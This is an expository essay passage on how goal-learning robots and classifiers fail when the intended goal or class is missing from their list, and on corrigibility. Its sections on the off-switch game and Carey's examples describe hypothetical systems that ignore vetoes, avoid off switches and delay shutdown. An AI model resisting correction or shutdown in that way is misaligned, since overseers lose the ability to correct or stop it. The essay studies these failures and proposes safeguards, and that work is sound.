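Here $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, which varies with the question's difficulty, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the most common wrong answer. The first factor is the chance that all the models are wrong, and the second is the chance that their answers match when they are all wrong.

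If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different developers, that rises to 7.0%. Multiplying by $s^4$, which is 0.41 when $s$ = 0.8, gives the share of questions on which all four agree on a wrong label, 2.9%. For an unseen class, all four are certain to be wrong, so they agree on a wrong label 41% of the time. Better models would reduce the 2.9% by being right more often, but they would reduce the 41% only if their wrong labels became more varied, and a short list of labels leaves little room for that. In mathematics, where the answer can be any number, wrong answers rarely coincide.

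### What outside evidence did to the consensus

Wang, Wang and Yang also tested whether evidence against a unanimous answer would change it. The language model wrote search queries for documents that might contradict the answer. The system retrieved the documents and asked for eight new answers, with instructions not to change the answer unless the evidence justified it. Across the three standard collections, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right.

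They repeated the test on one collection with parts of the procedure removed, to find out what caused the changes.

| What the model received | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence and a challenge to reconsider | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| The challenge alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The challenge and irrelevant documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Contrary evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

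The difference therefore came from the content of the documents, not the pressure to reconsider. But the collection had 646 right answers and only 100 wrong ones. The evidence changed about 27 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the abandoned answers had been correct. Deferring when an answer changes is therefore safer than adopting the new answer. Deferring on all 41 would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4% to about 12.2%, because 86 wrong answers did not change.

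A finer score did better. It combines how many of the eight new answers stayed the same with a measure of whether the original eight explanations supported one another. When the system used this score to choose which questions to answer, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

If the models have no label for the correct class, contrary evidence might still stop them from agreeing unanimously and so send the case to a person, but it could not lead them to the right answer.

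## A goal learner whose list of goals omits the intended one

Some robots and software assistants learn what a person wants by choosing from a list of candidate goals, called the *goal space*, based on the person's examples, orders or corrections. If the intended goal is missing from the list, the system is in the same position as the classifier that had to call an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", but the system also acts on its choice.

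### Asking when several concepts fit

In an old story about machine learning, the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well that researchers grow suspicious and find that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of American tanks on cloudy ones. The network had only learned to measure brightness. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats the story as a parable but adds a similar one from a real laboratory, as told by Tom Dietterich. A classifier distinguished types of bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day, because the laboratory had prepared each type on a different day.

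The missing ability is called *inductive ambiguity identification*. A system with this ability would detect that its pictures include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and that "Soviet" and "sunny" therefore fit the data equally well. It would then prompt the user to choose which one to use.

Asking the user questions helps only if the questions are about the right concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an essay by Yudkowsky, imagines a system that has learned to identify tank pictures by their brightness and asks only about borderline cases. It shows the user random patterns of medium brightness, the user answers "not tanks", and the system refines the wrong concept by concluding that a tank picture must be brighter still. The essay suggests blocking the concept the system learned first and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

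The method that Taylor and colleagues describe in most detail is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. It is a form of disagreement-based deferral in which the learner uses the person's answers to narrow its list of hypotheses. If one hypothesis is "tank type" and another is "brightness", they disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, and the person's answer eliminates one of them. For some simple lists of hypotheses, the learner is guaranteed to need only a limited number of questions and to make no serious mistakes.

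Like the guarantee for unanimous answers in selective classification, this promise requires a correct hypothesis on the list. Suppose the user wanted to separate crewed tanks from abandoned ones, and all the Soviet tanks in the pictures were crewed and all the American ones abandoned. A sunny picture of an abandoned Soviet tank then goes in the first group under both "tank type" and "brightness". Because the hypotheses agree, the learner wrongly groups the tank with the crewed ones without asking the user.

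Taylor and colleagues recognise this limit and write that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well and flag its predictions. One variant of KWIK learning tolerates some missing hypotheses, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even for straight-line rules. If the number of labels doubled with each measurement, thirty measurements would require about a billion labels.

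### How certainty grows while the fit stays poor

A learner that assigns probabilities to its candidate goals has the same problem, as an invented example shows. A robot watches a person carry coffee across a room by one of six routes and tries to infer the goal. It considers two:

- Under goal A, saving time, the person takes the fastest route 90% of the time and each of the other five 2% of the time.
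- Under goal B, keeping the cup low, the person takes the lowest route 99.5% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time.

The person's real goal, C, is to keep the coffee away from a visitor, and it isn't on the list. Under C, the person takes one of two detours, each with a probability of 0.5. Neither detour is the fastest or the lowest route, so every trip has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives after $n$ trips

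$$P(A \mid \text{trips}) = \frac{0.02^n}{0.02^n + 0.001^n} = \frac{1}{1 + (1/20)^n}.$$

| Trips seen | Probability of A | Probability of the trips under A | Under C | Chance of never taking the fastest route if A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.000008 | 0.125 | 0.1% |

After three trips, the robot is almost certain of a goal that explains the trips very badly. The calculation uses only the 20 to 1 ratio between the two goals, so the robot would be just as certain if both goals had made every trip a hundred times less probable. A poor fit shared by all the candidates cancels out, just as an error shared by several reward models cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

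Measures of disagreement don't help, because they shrink as the robot's belief concentrates on one goal. The entropy of that belief falls from 1 bit before the first trip to 0.0018 bits after the third.

The last column of the table checks absolute fit by showing how likely the trips would be if the leading goal were right. After three trips that probability is one in a thousand, which is good reason to doubt A. But the robot becomes confident in A before the check gives strong evidence against it. A robot that acts once it is 95% sure would act on A after a single trip, even though A would produce such a trip only one time in ten.

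### Measuring how well any goal explains a person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a check of this kind into a robot arm. They point out that even methods that track uncertainty consider *which* candidate goal is correct, not whether *any* of them is. Their arm carries a cup, and people correct it by pushing. In one example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's goals include distance from the table but not from people. Her push happens to bring the cup slightly closer to the table, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup lower.

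The method relies on a common model of human behaviour, in which people usually choose actions with a low cost but sometimes make mistakes. If $C_\theta(x)$ is the cost of movement $x$ under goal $\theta$, then

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how closely the person follows the goal. At zero, every movement is equally likely, and at high values the person almost always picks the one that best serves the goal. Most earlier methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the goal.

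Suppose two movements have costs of 1 and 3 under some goal, and a person chooses the one that costs 3. The model assigns that choice a probability of 12% with $\beta$ = 1 and 45% with $\beta$ = 0.1, so the choice is evidence for a low $\beta$. If the estimated $\beta$ is low for every goal on the list, none of the goals explains what the person did.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot considered nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and 19 goals, which gave different weights to efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The paper suggests that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold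 for every goal.

Twelve people gave demonstrations under several conditions:

- When they tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with a high $\beta$.
- When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a goal the robot didn't have, the probability spread over all 19 goals at the lowest values of $\beta$.
- With a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to protect the laptop.
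- When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot did have, most people lowered it gradually, while the ideal movement under the robot's formula goes straight down to the table. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the goal, but all twelve together did.

The laptop error is more serious for deferral. A missing goal can produce the same behaviour as a listed one, and the listed goal then fits well, so the robot has no reason to ask. Demonstrations in which the two goals require different movements can expose the error. With all twelve combined, the robot was less confident in the laptop goal than when people really were protecting the laptop, though it still slightly favoured that goal.

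### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

Estimating $\beta$ and the goal together is too slow while the arm is moving, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the person's push $u_H$ with the gentlest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

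where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. If a person pushes straight down with a squared effort of 10, and the gentlest push with the same effect on table distance has 9.5, then $\hat\beta$ is 7. If a sideways push also has a squared effort of 10 but a downward push of 3 would have lowered the cup as much, $\hat\beta$ is only 0.5. The person probably wasn't trying to lower the cup.

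The robot then changes its goal by

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\, \Delta\Phi,$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the known features, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $w$ is the estimated probability that those features explain the push. Ordinary methods in effect set $w$ to 1.

To learn what values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, the researchers had twelve people push the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then varied which of these features the program included. The value of $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for pushes aimed at an included feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for pushes aimed at an omitted one. But pushes aimed at an omitted feature still changed the included ones noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

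In the main study, twelve participants corrected the arm on four tasks, two of which involved a feature that the program lacked. On those two, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed $\beta$ (p = 0.001). When the program had the relevant feature, the two robots did about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

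These results are encouraging but come from an easy setting. The robot knew only a few features, and the study used the same kinds of correction for calibration and testing. An engineer can imitate a missing goal by removing a known one, as Siwek and colleagues did with pathogens, but an unforeseen goal may look different. The method also can't tell whether $\beta$ is low because the goal is missing or because the person doesn't behave as the formula assumes.

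The robot's response to a poor fit matters as much as detecting it. Bobu and colleagues consider having the robot either stop and ask or, if it works close to people, dismiss any push it can't explain and carry on with its task. Dismissing the push prevents false learning, but the robot then ignores people exactly when they care about something it can't represent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger in systems that modify themselves. Such a system might discard the concepts it needs to represent consent or deception because they seem redundant for earning reward. It would then treat human corrections about consent or deception as noise.

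### What a "none of these" hypothesis should predict

Another remedy is to add "none of these" to the list of goals. Bayes' rule can then raise its probability when the other goals fit the person's actions badly. This requires a probability for each action the person might take if none of the listed goals is right, and it isn't obvious what those probabilities should be.

The simplest choice is to treat all actions as equally likely under "none of these", which gives each of the six routes in the coffee example a probability of 1/6. If "none of these" starts with a probability of 1%, and A and B split the rest equally, its probability rises to 14% after one trip, 58% after two and 92% after three, so the robot would detect within three trips that something was missing from its list.

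The result depends on how many actions the robot distinguishes. If there were 1,000 possible routes, and A still gave each observed trip a probability of 0.02, "none of these" would give each trip only 0.001. After three trips, the probability of "none of these" would fall to less than three in a million, and the robot would again be almost certain of A. "None of these" can become the most probable hypothesis only if the listed goals predict the trips worse than random guessing does. A wrong goal that resembles the right one can easily predict them better than that, as the laptop goal did.

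The robot arm's method contains a version of this hypothesis. When the known features don't explain a push, the model treats the resulting feature values as random noise around those of the robot's planned movement. Bobu and colleagues show that if the noise is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the noise explanation gives almost no probability to any actual push, so the robot always learns from the push and never detects a missing goal. They set the width with the calibration data and had no automatic way to do it. Like an "anything else" label, the hypothesis detects only the kinds of misfit that its designers prepared it for.

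Even a well-chosen "none of these" hypothesis doesn't determine what the robot should do, because unlike a goal, it doesn't rank the robot's possible actions. The engineer has to add a separate rule, such as having the robot stop and ask.

### A longer list of goals

An alternative is to include more goals. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders from an imperfect person, infers what the person values, and then either obeys or does what it thinks is better. The person's goal depended on ten features. When the robot's model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than one with the correct model and still learned to do better than it would have by following the orders. When the model lacked some of the ten features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one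 that obeyed every order.

For example, suppose a robot knows about two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. A goal is a pair of weights on these features. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never has a reason to prefer it, even when a person orders it. If the middle action scores well on a third feature that the person cares about, adding that feature to the model gives the robot a goal that explains the order.

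A longer list of goals may still omit the right one, and it makes the omission harder to notice. Suppose the coffee robot has one goal for each of the six routes, and each goal gives its own route a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%. After one trip by the first detour, the goal for that detour fits perfectly. If the person then alternates between the two detours, half of the trips count as mistakes under that goal. The chance of at least two mistakes in four trips is still 5%. The chance of seeing half the trips go wrong falls below one in a thousand only after twelve trips, whereas the check on the short list reached that level in three. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, since in a rich enough goal space some hypothesis may always explain a single demonstration, and only a large and varied set of demonstrations can show that no hypothesis explains them all.

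Adding candidate goals also increases ambiguity when the right goal is on the list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a case where every best action under the true goal is also a best action under another goal. Suppose the true goal has one best action, and the other goal has that action and one more. A perfectly rational person who picks at random among the best actions always takes the shared action under the true goal, but takes it only half the time under the other. If the learner starts out considering the two goals equally likely, seeing that action raises the probability of the true goal only to two-thirds. If both goals have the same single best action, the learner can never distinguish them by watching the person in that situation.

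A system could add goals as it learns about them instead of fixing a long list in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that talks to the user. A shopping assistant may start with the goal "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy". After each exchange, the language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. One version then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The assistant acts on sets that win a high enough share of their comparisons, and can otherwise continue the conversation.

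The scoring partly checks absolute fit by giving both sets a loss when they seem equally unlikely, so a poor set doesn't necessarily pass just because its rivals are as bad. In tests on shopping, household robotics and programming, the method matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best answer or settles on the right goal. The language model both proposes and judges the goals, so a goal stays off the list if the model never proposes it and the user never mentions it.

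### Deference that the wrong goal can undo

If no list is certain to be complete, the system could let people overrule it whatever goal it has inferred. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The best-known argument that goal learners will be corrigible comes from the off-switch game, which *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains step by step. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The person knows the action's value $U$ and allows it only if $U$ is positive, while switching off is worth zero. Proposing is therefore worth

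$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0),$$

which is at least as much as acting or switching off. The robot defers because the person has information that it lacks.

The robot's incentive to ask shrinks as it becomes more certain of the goal. Suppose an action is worth 10 under goal A and −10 under goal B. When the two goals are equally probable, acting is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 5. After the three coffee trips, the robot is wrongly certain of A, so asking is worth only about 0.001 more than acting, and even a tiny penalty for asking would make the robot act.

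An explicit veto may not stop the robot either. If the robot assumes that people give the wrong instruction 10% of the time, one veto lowers the probability of A only from 0.9999 to 0.9989, and the robot still expects to gain by acting. It would change its decision only after five independent vetoes in a row, and it would then conclude that the goal was B.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a case in which no number of vetoes would help. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has entered the formula with the wrong sign, as $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty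 system assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$ and whatever the person orders.

In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding an off switch that the system is free to ignore doesn't change this. All the values on the faulty system's list favour the same action, and the true value of −50 isn't on the list.

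Carey then considers a system that always shuts down when told to. The person can order the safe action first and shutdown second. A correct system takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one disobeys the first order but obeys the second and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the switch. If another path lets it do so, the faulty system takes that path. A large reward for shutting down makes a correct system shut down as well. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch brings a slight net loss, and fails if it brings a slight net gain.

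### Checks and replies

Milli and colleagues had proposed a test that would catch some of these errors. The robot obeys its first $B$ orders without question. For each order $o_i$, it also works out which action it would have chosen if it had learned the person's goal from that order alone, and calculates how often the two match:

$$\tilde{O} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{chosen action}_i = o_i\big].$$

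A robot that learns by picking the best-fitting goal should almost always choose the action it was ordered to take, unless no goal on its list makes that action best. If the share of orders it matches during a trial period is too far below 1, the robot obeys every later order. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well when none were.

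The test would probably catch Carey's sign error, because an order to take the safe action fits neither value of $\theta$. But it would miss another of Carey's examples, in which the system's model of the world records a good action and a bad one as the same action. A person repeatedly orders the good action. The system's predictions of the orders look perfect, so it passes the test, but whenever it acts on its own it performs the bad action. A check of fit can't detect a difference that the system doesn't record, just as a detector that used only colour and length couldn't find the infected seeds.

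Carey accepts that the off-switch result holds if the programmers make no mistakes, but argues that people need an off switch for when other safeguards have failed. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't provide a design.

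Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly proposes a system with five separate objectives, ranking deference and keeping the switch available above the task. The task's reward is bounded, so it can't outweigh deference, however large a mistaken goal makes it seem. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty about the goal. It still requires engineers to have specified deference correctly, and a person has to notice that something is wrong before using the switch.

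*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* offers a partial defence of goal learners. It finds that they stop being strictly corrigible if the game lasts many rounds, the person makes mistakes or asking carries a penalty. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, a robot told to shut down may wait and propose something else, because it could still be useful later. But the robots in these examples mostly pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. The essay suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The robots' caution is reassuring only when the robot's list of possible goals lets it learn from the rejection, which Carey's faulty system can't do. A commenter on the essay likewise argues that errors in the robot's model are a bigger problem than human irrationality, which does little harm if the robot knows what form the irrationality takes.

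Deferring on everything is also impractical. The essay describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would need too much attention to be of much use.

Christiano (2016), in an online exchange with Yudkowsky, would rather not rely on a learned concept. Their example is a system that makes burritos and must not make poisonous ones. Christiano feels "hopeless" about expecting a system to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as people intend. He would instead define a burrito as whatever a judging process would accept, and run that process on a small random sample of the burritos. If the judge checks 1% of them and uses fifty times as many resources on each as the system used to make it, checking uses half as many resources as production. The judge needs no list of goals, but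 it has to recognise harms that its designers didn't foresee. Christiano calls finding a strategy that lets it succeed the biggest open problem for his approach.
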